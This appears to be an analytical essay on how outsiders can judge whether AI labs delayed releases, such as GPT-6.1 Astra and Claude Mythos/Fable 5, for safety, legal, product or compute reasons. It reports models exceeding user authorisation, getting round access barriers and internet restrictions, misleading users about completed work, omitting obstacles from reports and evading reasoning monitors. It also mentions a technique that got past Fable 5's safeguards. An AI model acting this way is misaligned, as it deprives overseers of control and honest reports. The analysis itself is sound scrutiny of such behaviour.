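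Every lab can make its promise to pause depend on its rivals, and if they all do, no one has promised anything. Whether the condition holds is also a matter of judgement, and the company that would lose money by pausing decides. The events of August weaken the first objection somewhat, because OpenAI, the main rival, paused some training while Anthropic carried on. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a positive sign and a possible guide for other labs. But OpenAI's pause was short, and one example doesn't show that a rival would stop for six months.

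Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for labs to verify that their models behave. He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but added that without a pause it would have lost more of its researchers, which is a commercial reason for a safety measure.

Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause after a bad test result, so failing to pause would have been a visible breach. Since the policy changed in February, pausing has been voluntary. That makes a pause more impressive if the motive was safety, but harder for outsiders to tell apart from one made for other reasons. The old pledge can't have forced the delay that Anthropic announced in November.

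### A government order: Claude Fable 5

A company can't rewrite a government order, so an order is stronger evidence of why a release was delayed. The clearest case is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later, it cut off everyone's access to both. The models were already on sale, so this was not a release delay, but the same method applies.

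Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the suspension to an export control directive that the company received at 5:21 pm on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, whether in the United States or abroad. The government had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it later explained.

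The order is not public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), its likely legal basis is a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

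An outsider therefore depends on people who have seen the order, but here they include people on both sides. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that a US official confirmed the directive, and Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the government's work with Anthropic during the restrictions. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was justified, but neither disputed that it existed, so the company's account of who caused the suspension is about as reliable as such accounts get.

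The two sides also agree that the government issued the order because it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers asked the model to find faults in software, which it did, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a fault. The two sides disagree on how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same faults, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. According to TheZvi's *AI #173*, the administration complained that Amodei did not take the problem seriously enough when officials called him, and that he argued instead of shutting the model down.

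The government's reasons are less clear. Some observers suspected that it had singled out Anthropic, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security points out that the government could end this speculation by publishing its reasons. Whatever those reasons were, Anthropic took the model down to obey the law, not out of caution. The company said at the time that the safeguards were strong and the order was a misunderstanding, so the suspension is not an example of its restraint.

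The way the suspension ended points to the same cause. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. In between, Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a share of its compute for testing. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. TheZvi had argued while the models were down that the fault could not be fixed without removing much of the model's coding skill. He was wrong about the government's terms but partly right about the side effects.

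Fortune reported that the suspension lasted two weeks, while DW reported about three. The order was in force for 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, and customers waited one day longer.

Governments can also request limits on a release without ordering them. DW reports that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A lab that agrees to such a request has made its own decision, though perhaps under considerable pressure, so the government is only part of the reason. Evidence of an order would be a document with legal force, and there seems to have been none for Astra. The government was still working out a voluntary review of new models that August, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take.

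### A product missing from one region

Laws more often delay a product in one place than everywhere. TheZvi gives an example from June 2026, when Apple would not bring its new AI version of the Siri voice assistant to Europe because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition between large technology platforms. Launching there would have required Apple to give rival assistants the same access to users' data as Siri. Apple was unwilling to do that, for what TheZvi considers obvious security reasons.

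This is a one-paragraph remark by a commentator, so it is weak evidence of Apple's motives. But it does show that a delay attributed to a law can still involve a choice. The law allowed the new Siri on a condition, and Apple preferred to stay out of the market. Apple may have feared that a careless or malicious assistant would leak private messages, and it may also have wanted to keep an advantage over its rivals. Either motive would lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from the law alone which mattered more.

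If a company sells a product in the United States but holds it back in Europe, the product is presumably finished and works, and the company presumably considers it safe enough for Americans. The cause of the delay is then probably particular to Europe, usually a law, a regulator or a missing translation. However, the area where a product is withheld doesn't always match the scope of the rule behind the delay. The Fable 5 order discriminated by nationality, but the suspension was worldwide because the company couldn't tell its users apart.

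### When fear of liability looks like caution

A lab may also delay a release because it fears what a court or regulator might do later. This legal motive is the hardest to detect, because a lab worried about lawsuits and a lab worried about harm both tend to run more tests, add safeguards and keep detailed records. A lab that fears lawsuits also has a good reason to call the delay a safety measure, since a public statement that it feared being sued could be used against it.

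OpenAI had grounds for such a fear in August 2026. On August 4, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company about the Hugging Face break-in. They said OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records. Three days later, OpenAI announced the hold on Astra. A critic could reasonably suspect that the lawyers influenced the decision.

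Of the three things outsiders can look at to separate the two motives, the most direct is who signs off on the release. If safety and security staff decide when the hold ends, safety is probably the issue. If the general counsel has to approve, liability is at least part of it. Companies seldom publish who signs off. OpenAI did say in August that its safety, security and research teams receive the alarms and can stop a training run, but that covers training, not the decision to sell a model.

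Where a hold applies is also a clue to the lab's motive. A lab that fears harm should hold the model everywhere, because dangerous code is equally dangerous in every country, while a lab that fears lawsuits will worry most about places with the strictest laws or the most active prosecutors. OpenAI restricted Astra by type of user and task, and its announcements made no distinction between countries. This favours safety over liability only moderately, because attorneys general from several states had complained and a lab can't easily withhold a model from some states and not others.

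The most useful sign is the change that ends the hold. A safety hold should end when the model, its safeguards or the test results have changed, whereas a liability hold can end with the model unchanged because a court has ruled, a regulator has given an assurance or the company has rewritten its contracts so that customers bear the risk. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests, added monitors and measured the difference. Nobody reported that the attorneys general had dropped their inquiry or promised not to sue. OpenAI had also restricted some research runs immediately after the July break-in, before the letter arrived, which suggests that safety was a motive.

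The company's lawyers may still have influenced the decision. They may well have pushed for the same safeguards as the safety staff, in which case either legal or safety concerns alone would have been enough to delay the release. The records that the attorneys general told OpenAI to keep would show who argued for what, if they ever become public.

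## Separating safety failures from ordinary product defects

Most delays have no published threshold or government order behind them, so an outsider has to judge the fault itself. That is hard when the same fault makes a model both dangerous and a poor product. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to remove duplicates from its customer list. The agent can't match some entries, so it writes to 400 customers to ask for their addresses, then reports that it only tidied the list. The agent is a bad tool for the company, and it is also dangerous because it contacts people without permission and gives a false account of what it did.

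OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats a model's false account of its work as a safety matter for two reasons. False accounts make the model harder for people to supervise, and a model that deceives its users may also tend to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations. The same failure is also a product defect, for example when a customer pays for research based on a search that never ran.

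A rough way to separate safety failures from product defects is to ask who bears the harm. A model that writes slow code harms the buyer, who can complain or switch to a rival, while a model that logs into a stranger's server harms someone who never chose to use it. When a fault does both kinds of harm, we can't infer from its description why the lab held the model back, so we have to look at what the lab did.

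### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* gives the timing as "as soon as October 2026", which sounds more like a target than a fixed date. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

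The Journal reported two failures in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model carried on with tasks beyond what the user had authorised, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also misled users about what it had and hadn't done. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed less of this deception, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

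Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the new model was better in other respects, writing better and handling complex jobs on its own. It was also less prone to "laziness", the industry's word for stopping early or taking an easy shortcut. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle.

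Suppose an agent has to repair a booking page and finds that it needs a password. A lazy agent gives up, and an overreaching one uses a colleague's password that it finds in a shared folder. The user would like the agent to stop and ask. If the lab's training rewards only finished repairs, it discourages both giving up and asking, and it rewards taking the password. That training could make a model less lazy but also less safe. OpenAI has not shown that this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September it was still looking for the cause.

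News reports variously called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, a pause and a cancellation. It was a case of withholding, because OpenAI gave up on releasing that version. The company planned to reuse the underlying base model for later GPT-6 models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the announcement. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra.

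In the meantime they could use GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller and cheaper model that OpenAI released on September 29. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* (labs charge by the token, a fragment of a word). Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol equalled GPT-6 Astra on one coding test and came within 2.1 points of it on a test of computer use. The article discusses both the Astra already on sale and the shelved one, but these comparisons are almost certainly with the one on sale. OpenAI published safety results for another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, so it held back only the most capable of the three.

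OpenAI seems to have published no test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. It updated the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 22 with results for two smaller models and on September 29 with a section on a new agent product, but the change log has no entry for the shelved model. Outsiders therefore know which two faults the company found but not how often they occurred. Jain's statement suggests a near miss, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, citing the news agency AFP, says the model "often ignored instructions", and outsiders can't tell which description is closer without those rates.

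### What each explanation predicts

"It was a bad product" can mean that the model was weak overall, or that it was strong but too unreliable for customers to trust. The first is much easier to test. The table gives four questions an outsider can ask and the answer to expect under each explanation.

| Question | If the lab feared harm | If the model was a poor product |
|---|---|---|
| Did earlier models with the same fault go on sale? | No, or the new model was clearly more dangerous | Often yes, so something else explains the wait |
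| What did the lab change before release? | It added a safeguard, or trained against the dangerous behaviour | It improved general ability, speed or price |
| Did the model lag its rivals on benchmarks? | No particular reason to expect it | Yes, if it was weak overall |
| Did staff go on using it? | Less than before, or under tighter controls | Yes, wherever it was useful |

No single answer is conclusive. A model can be both dangerous and mediocre, for instance, so a poor score doesn't rule out a real safety concern. The answers are most useful when several agree.

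### Whether OpenAI sold models with the same fault

The closest published measure of the scope fault is a test of how models respond to warnings. The model works in a simulated office and runs into a barrier, such as a message refusing it access. OpenAI counts how often the model looks for a way around the barrier instead of respecting it, as it should. At the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent.

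The best evidence against the safety explanation is that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol about a week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorisation. The test already existed when GPT-6 Sol came out, and Digital Trends reports that the model tried to get round barriers in 64.4 percent of these runs. The sale of GPT-5.6 Sol is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI built the test only after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra.

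There are two good replies to this argument. The first is that overreach does more damage in a more capable model. GPT-6 Astra can break into well-protected systems, and GPT-6.1 Astra was an improved version of it. But OpenAI describes the situations in this test as mostly low-stakes, and runs the test without the outer safeguards that customers' versions have. The second is that OpenAI may judge each model against the one it replaces. GPT-6 Sol was about as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. (OpenAI revised some of its tests in September, so the two Sol figures may not be strictly comparable.) But a product manager would also want a rule against getting worse, because few customers want an upgrade that lies to them more often.

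GPT-6.2 Astra makes the rule look less strict. In a system card passage quoted in TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. This fault resembles the second one in GPT-6.1 Astra but is milder. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading the programs that monitor its reasoning. It released the model anyway, so it evidently doesn't stop a release every time a model does worse on a safety measure.

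If OpenAI accepted somewhat less honest reporting in November, that problem alone probably wasn't enough to stop a release in September. The scope fault was more likely the deciding reason, unless the shelved model's reports were much more misleading than its successor's. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the rate of misleading reports for both models.

Laziness is a useful comparison because it is almost purely a product defect. A lazy agent wastes the buyer's time and money but doesn't break into anything. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, the lazier model, and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, which overreached but was better at finishing difficult work. This fits the safety explanation considerably better than the product explanation. A defender of the product explanation could answer that GPT-6 Astra improved so much on earlier models that buyers forgave its laziness, while a minor update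 has to be better in every respect.

### More training or a new safeguard

The kind of repair is a weak clue to whether a failure was a safety problem or an ordinary defect. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to find the root cause and then use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, but labs repair nearly everything this way, from bad arithmetic to a willingness to help build weapons. Better clues are which behaviour the new training rewards and whether the lab then repeats the test that the model failed.

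OpenAI could instead have tried its confirmation policy, which tells its agents when they must stop and get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase. In simulated office work designed to tempt models into mistakes, the policy cut the share of runs with a harmful outcome from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

A lab with an overreaching but profitable model might sell it with a stricter policy and accept more interruptions for the user. OpenAI instead returned GPT-6.1 Astra to training. It may have found that instructions didn't restrain the model enough, which would be a safety reason. It may also have judged that an agent that keeps asking for permission would annoy customers and lose the persistence advantage the new version was meant to offer, which would be a product reason.

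The successor also fits both explanations. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on tests of agents at work, where the scope fault would show, so OpenAI appears to have brought that behaviour back to the old level before it sold the model. But according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI also advertised documents that follow the user's directions more closely and "read less like AI". Some of the 50 days surely went into ordinary improvement, since a company that has to postpone a launch anyway has good reason to use the time.

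A lab could make this clue much stronger by publishing results from the same test for the shelved model and its replacement. If the scope fault had fallen from, say, 40 percent to 17 percent while the coding scores stayed flat, we would know the extra weeks went to safety. If the coding scores had risen while the scope fault stayed flat, that would suggest the delay was mostly commercial.

### Benchmarks and the persistence problem

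A weak model should score poorly on benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models. OpenAI published no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, but according to reports based on the Journal's article, it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still selling as its "most intelligent model". If that is true, it rules out the simplest product explanation, that the model was weak overall.

The claim comes from OpenAI, however, and a company abandoning a disappointing model has a reason to call it brilliant but dangerous. But OpenAI also admitted that the model deceived users. It did so while Florida was suing it for knowingly releasing unsafe products, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports. If OpenAI had only wanted to hide a dull model, it could have given a vaguer and less damaging excuse, or said nothing, since it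 had never announced the October date.

The Florida case also gives OpenAI a legal reason to be careful with faults it has already documented. If OpenAI sold a model after its own researchers had recorded that it misleads users, the state would have good evidence. This reason applies equally whether we call the fault a hazard or a defect.

Most agent benchmarks count finished tasks, so an agent that never gives up tends to do well, even when it finishes by means its user would have forbidden. Greater persistence could therefore have both raised GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and caused its scope failures. If so, a better score would show that the model was not lazy, but not that customers would have liked it. Scores from outside testers who also record how the model reached its answers would be more informative.

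### Use inside the company

OpenAI restricted its own engineers' use of GPT-6 Astra when it feared the model, so an outsider should ask whether it did the same with GPT-6.1 Astra. Since the summer, OpenAI's rules have required an Astra model to pass alignment tests before anyone in the company can use it, and then to go through a period of restricted use before staff in general get it as a coding agent. These tests should stop a model that exceeds its authorisation.

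None of the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra states whether staff kept access. In late September, OpenAI was also pausing most tool use by its most capable models after one of them got round its internet restrictions. The company says the two matters are separate, according to Digital Trends. If staff couldn't use GPT-6.1 Astra then, the pause alone would explain it, so the loss of access wouldn't show how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was. Whether they regained access in October, after the pause ended, would be more informative.

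Even continued internal use would not refute the safety explanation. Staff work under monitors that can stop a session, and there are far fewer staff than customers, so a lab can reasonably think a model is safe enough for 200 trained engineers but not for every subscriber. Only unrestricted internal use, with no added monitoring, would count strongly against a claim that the lab feared the model's behaviour.

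### Delays at Google and Meta

Three cases at other companies show how much depends on who gives the reason and how specific it is.

Meta's Behemoth is a clear example of a model held back for poor performance. In April 2025, Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed Behemoth, the largest, which was still in training. The following month The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had postponed the launch from April to June and then to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had not attributed the delay to safety.

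By the tests above, Behemoth looks like a quality delay. Nobody named a dangerous behaviour, and the engineers were trying to improve its general ability. The benchmark test, however, would have misled anyone who relied on Meta's own figures, because in April the company claimed that Behemoth beat leading rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on several tests of mathematics and science. A lab can choose tests on which its model does well, so the comparison with rivals needs results from outside the lab. Unnamed insiders have their own motives, but this leak embarrassed Meta, so the company is unlikely to have planted it.

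Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is harder to classify. United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved the model while continuing to release new versions of Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. Performance and infrastructure are the natural explanations, and neither concerns safety. But the continued Flash releases don't show which is right. A disappointing large model or a shortage of chips to run it would both fit this pattern, since small models need fewer chips. So would a danger that appears only in the largest model, as with OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Sol. To narrow down the cause, an outsider would need scores for the shelved model, or an explanation from a named person at Google that others could check.

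According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a launch of Muse, the family of models that followed Llama, over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay helped his case because it made Meta an example of a company that can restrain itself without being told to.

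Because he spoke on the record, his statement is easier to hold against him later than an anonymous leak would be. But "safety and security" is a broad phrase. It could cover a model that helps people write malicious software, which endangers people other than the user, or an app that exposes its users' private messages, which is closer to a product defect. The questions about earlier models and about the repair can only be answered for a specific fault. Jain named two faults for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can argue about that case in detail even without the test results.

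## Separating safety from a shortage of compute

A shortage of chips is easy to mistake for caution, because a lab that is short of chips and a lab that fears misuse may both release a new model to only a few customers at first.

### How a shortage limits a launch

A larger model usually needs more chip time for each answer. Suppose a lab's chips are 90 percent busy with its current model, and its new model needs five times as much chip time per answer. Once just under 3 percent of requests move to the new model, every chip is busy. If 10 percent move, the lab needs 26 percent more chips than it has, and even customers still using the current model get slow answers or error messages.

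The analyst Ben Thompson describes this as an opportunity cost in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Chips are expensive to buy and fairly cheap to run, so a company keeps all of them busy and has to turn away one customer to serve another. His example is Microsoft, which missed investors' growth expectations for its Azure cloud business because it had used chips for its own products. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said Azure's growth would have been over 40 percent if it had received all the chips that came online in two quarters.

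A lab short of compute can raise the price, cap how much each customer uses, reserve the model for its most expensive plan, or postpone the launch. Flat-rate subscribers are the hardest customers to serve because their extra use brings in no extra money. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan gives a heavy user $8,000 worth of Claude tokens. A lab short of chips should therefore keep a large new model off those plans for a while and sell it by the token, at a price high enough to limit demand. The shortage gives the lab a reason to raise prices and limit use, but not to restrict what customers do with the model.

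### GPT-4.5, a shortage that OpenAI admitted

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, but in ChatGPT only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-4.5 to Pro users only*, Altman said the company had meant to give it to the cheaper Plus plan the same day but didn't have enough GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Users had already noticed slow answers from GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. In a post quoted by Slashdot, Altman wrote, "We've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs". He promised tens of thousands more the following week and said Plus subscribers would get the model then.

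The price also suggests a shortage. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times its rates for GPT-4o.

The original plan became public only when Altman withdrew it, which would normally make it a weak baseline, but he had little reason to invent it. Although growing too fast is a fairly flattering problem, he was also telling paying customers that the company couldn't serve them. He named a date and a rough quantity of chips, so they could complain a week later if the chips hadn't arrived.

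When only a chip shortage is delaying a wider release, outsiders see the highest-paying customers get the model first, whoever they are and whatever they want it for. An older product has already slowed down. The wider release depends on a delivery of hardware, and nobody proposes to change the model in the meantime.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the hardest case to classify because there is good evidence of both a safety concern and a compute shortage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff first got an early version for internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour delay to check whether it might damage the company's own systems. This was the first time Anthropic had done such a review.

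A data leak then exposed drafts of the launch page. Fortune (2026) reported on March 26 that a draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and that Anthropic planned to start with a small group of early-access users. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was being "deliberate" about the release because of the model's strength, and that testing with a few early customers was standard in the industry.

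On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it gave access to organisations that would use the model to find and fix faults in important software, under a programme described in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic started with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. The list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

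The company said in the system card that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and that attackers could use the same ability if the model were widely available. It said the decision was "largely due to" these capabilities, which leaves room for other reasons. A footnote adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision, so outsiders can't check it against a published threshold the way they can with GPT-6 Astra.

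The danger is easier to check than the motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that went unnoticed for 27 years, and a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that gave the model full control of a machine. Both now have patches, so the flaws were real. Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws in total, but 99 percent of them had no fix at the time, and it had not reported how many had been validated. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned large banks about the model, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Those warnings show that officials took Anthropic seriously, but the officials may have been relying on what Anthropic told them.

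Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on June 9 under the name Claude Fable 5. New misuse classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers) to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspended the model three days after its release to comply with a government order.

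In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief session. Safeguards this strong, though imperfect, could plausibly have taken two months to build. But these results don't show that customers were waiting for the safeguards rather than for chips.

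Even the length of the hold is open to argument. Amodei counts four months, from February to June. But 42 of the 105 days between first internal use and the release of Fable 5 came before the April announcement, and labs normally spend some weeks testing a new model before they sell it. The hold is clear only for the nine weeks from April 7 to June 9, when Anthropic had announced a working model and was refusing to sell it to the public.

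### The case for a compute shortage

On the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession* that Anthropic had built a model it lacked the hardware to run, and that the constraint was "not primarily about safety". Thompson was more careful. He supported using Mythos to find and fix bugs, but pointed out that Anthropic had other reasons to limit access, since it was already short of compute for its existing models and users were accusing it of having made Claude worse over the previous month. Offering Mythos to subscribers would have deepened the shortage.

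OpenAI made this argument in a memo to its investors. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI put its own computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 (data centres are usually measured by the electricity they draw). Mint also reports that Claude had suffered outages and that Anthropic had cut off support for OpenClaw, an outside platform for running AI agents. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, attributes the disruptions to a surge in demand after Anthropic released new products and had a public dispute with the Pentagon.

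These sources are less independent than they look. OpenAI cited Thompson in its memo, and news articles then reported the memo, so treating them as separate sources counts one analyst's inference several times. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic for investors' money and had to justify its own enormous spending on data centres. Its estimate of Anthropic's capacity may still be about right.

The outages are better evidence because customers experienced them directly. They make it very likely that Anthropic was short of chips that spring. Selling a larger model would have worsened a shortage that was already disrupting service on the older models.

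The leaked draft is the sceptics' best evidence. The Decoder quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls the model "very expensive for us to serve" and says it is working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic made efficiency a condition for general release before anyone had accused it of hiding a shortage. The 60 percent price cut in June suggests that it met the condition. Anthropic could have cut its margin instead, but that would be an odd thing for a company to do while short of chips.

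The draft is also evidence against assuming that Anthropic would otherwise have put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. If Anthropic had no such plan, its April 7 announcement did not cancel a general release. The safety concern could still have mattered a great deal. The draft described gradually widening access through Anthropic's ordinary developer service, whereas the April programme admitted only chosen organisations and restricted them to security work. So the concern may have narrowed and slowed a release that Anthropic had already planned to stage because of cost.

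Two other arguments for a shortage are weaker. Anthropic signed a deal with Google and Broadcom that April for more computing capacity, about 3.5 gigawatts according to Inc. Russia, which shows that it expected to need far more. But that capacity won't start to arrive until 2027, so it can't explain why a release became possible in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* also mentions speculation that Mythos has ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which would make it very expensive to run. This speculation is based partly on Elon Musk's remarks about a model his own company was training.

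If smaller models already on sale could find the flaws Mythos can find, withholding it would protect few people, and a shortage of chips would look like the likelier motive. Anthropic gave this some support when it argued against the June order that less capable models could find the same flaws. But the flaws in that case were few, minor and already known, and finding them is much easier than searching an operating system for one that experts had missed for 27 years. A smaller model can sometimes recognise a flaw when shown the right few lines of code, yet be unable to find it unaided.

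### The replies

A lab that is short of chips can still sell a model to customers who pay by the token, by raising the price until demand falls to what its chips can handle. OpenAI had too few chips for GPT-4.5 and sold it anyway, at a higher price than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have done the same, but it refused to sell Mythos Preview to the public at any price, and its partners' terms restricted them to cybersecurity. A chip shortage doesn't explain the cybersecurity restriction, because a request to write a tax program uses the same chips as a request to find a bug.

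The reply is incomplete. A lab whose existing customers already suffer outages may not want to sell to newcomers even at a high price, because it could lose the old customers for good. Anthropic's giveaway of up to $100 million of usage is only weak evidence against a shortage. That figure is a maximum valued at list price, and the usage probably took a modest amount of compute for a company that had pledged to invest $50 billion in American data centres.

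Anthropic gave much better evidence on June 9, when it sold Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to vetted partners. Both had the same price, and a token should cost Anthropic about the same to produce with either version. A chip shortage would therefore give the company no reason to restrict only Mythos 5, but a fear of cyberattacks would.

Anthropic kept this distinction as its models became cheaper. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, and is still available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Security teams also have to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic's cheaper line. The June 12 order showed that the government was willing to intervene, which gave Anthropic a legal reason to be strict as well, but the company had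 already restricted Mythos 5 by then.

Anthropic said it was still short of compute when it released Fable 5. It planned to include the model in subscription plans only until June 22, after which subscribers would need to buy usage credits, and said it would restore normal access "when sufficient capacity allows". Quartz (2026) reports the same terms. Anthropic therefore handled its June shortage much as OpenAI had with GPT-4.5, by selling the model by the token and rationing the flat-rate plans. It could perhaps have done the same in April, but the June model seems to have been much cheaper to run, so the comparison isn't exact. Demand may also have been easing. Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that companies had begun to limit their spending on tokens by then.

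OpenAI's behaviour also supports the safety explanation, because it had more chips and still made a similar choice about a similar ability. While telling investors that it had plenty of compute, it was planning its own cybersecurity product for a small group of partners, according to Big Technology. In September it restricted the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in the same way. However, it might also have been copying a rival's successful announcement.

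Thompson moved closer to Anthropic's account after trying Fable 5 in June, writing that he could accept that the cautious roll-out had been justified. He had not withdrawn his point about compute, and the two views are compatible.

Anthropic's own statements are much weaker evidence. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, as saying the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the guardrails. A company that had been waiting for the model to become cheaper to serve could easily have said the same thing.

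Amodei went further in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). On Mythos he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic quite plausibly did lose part of its lead, but it would have lost the same part if it had been waiting for chips, so the loss doesn't show whether safety or a shortage of compute caused the delay. His statement would be stronger evidence that safety caused it if he had said that Anthropic had the capacity for a general release in April or May, but the quoted passage doesn't address this.

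### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a delay caused only by fear of misuse with one caused only by a shortage of chips. "Neither" in the last column marks rows that don't help tell the two apart.

| Question | If Anthropic feared misuse | If Anthropic lacked chips | What happened | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who got access in April? | Trusted organisations, for approved uses | Whoever paid most | Chosen organisations, for security work only | Safety |
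| Who got access in June? | The public, but only with safeguards | The same customers for both versions | The public got Fable 5 and vetted partners got Mythos 5 | Safety, strongly |
| What was the price? | No particular price | High, then lower once serving became cheaper | $25/$125, then $10/$50 | Compute, slightly |
| What did the usage caps limit? | Dangerous subjects | The amount of use | Classifiers limited subjects, and subscription rules limited the amount | Neither |
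| What changed before wider release? | Safeguards | The cost of serving, or the number of chips | New classifiers and a much lower price | Neither |
| Did staff use the model? | Yes, after checks on its behaviour | Yes, since staff are few | Yes, from February 24, after a 24-hour review | Neither |

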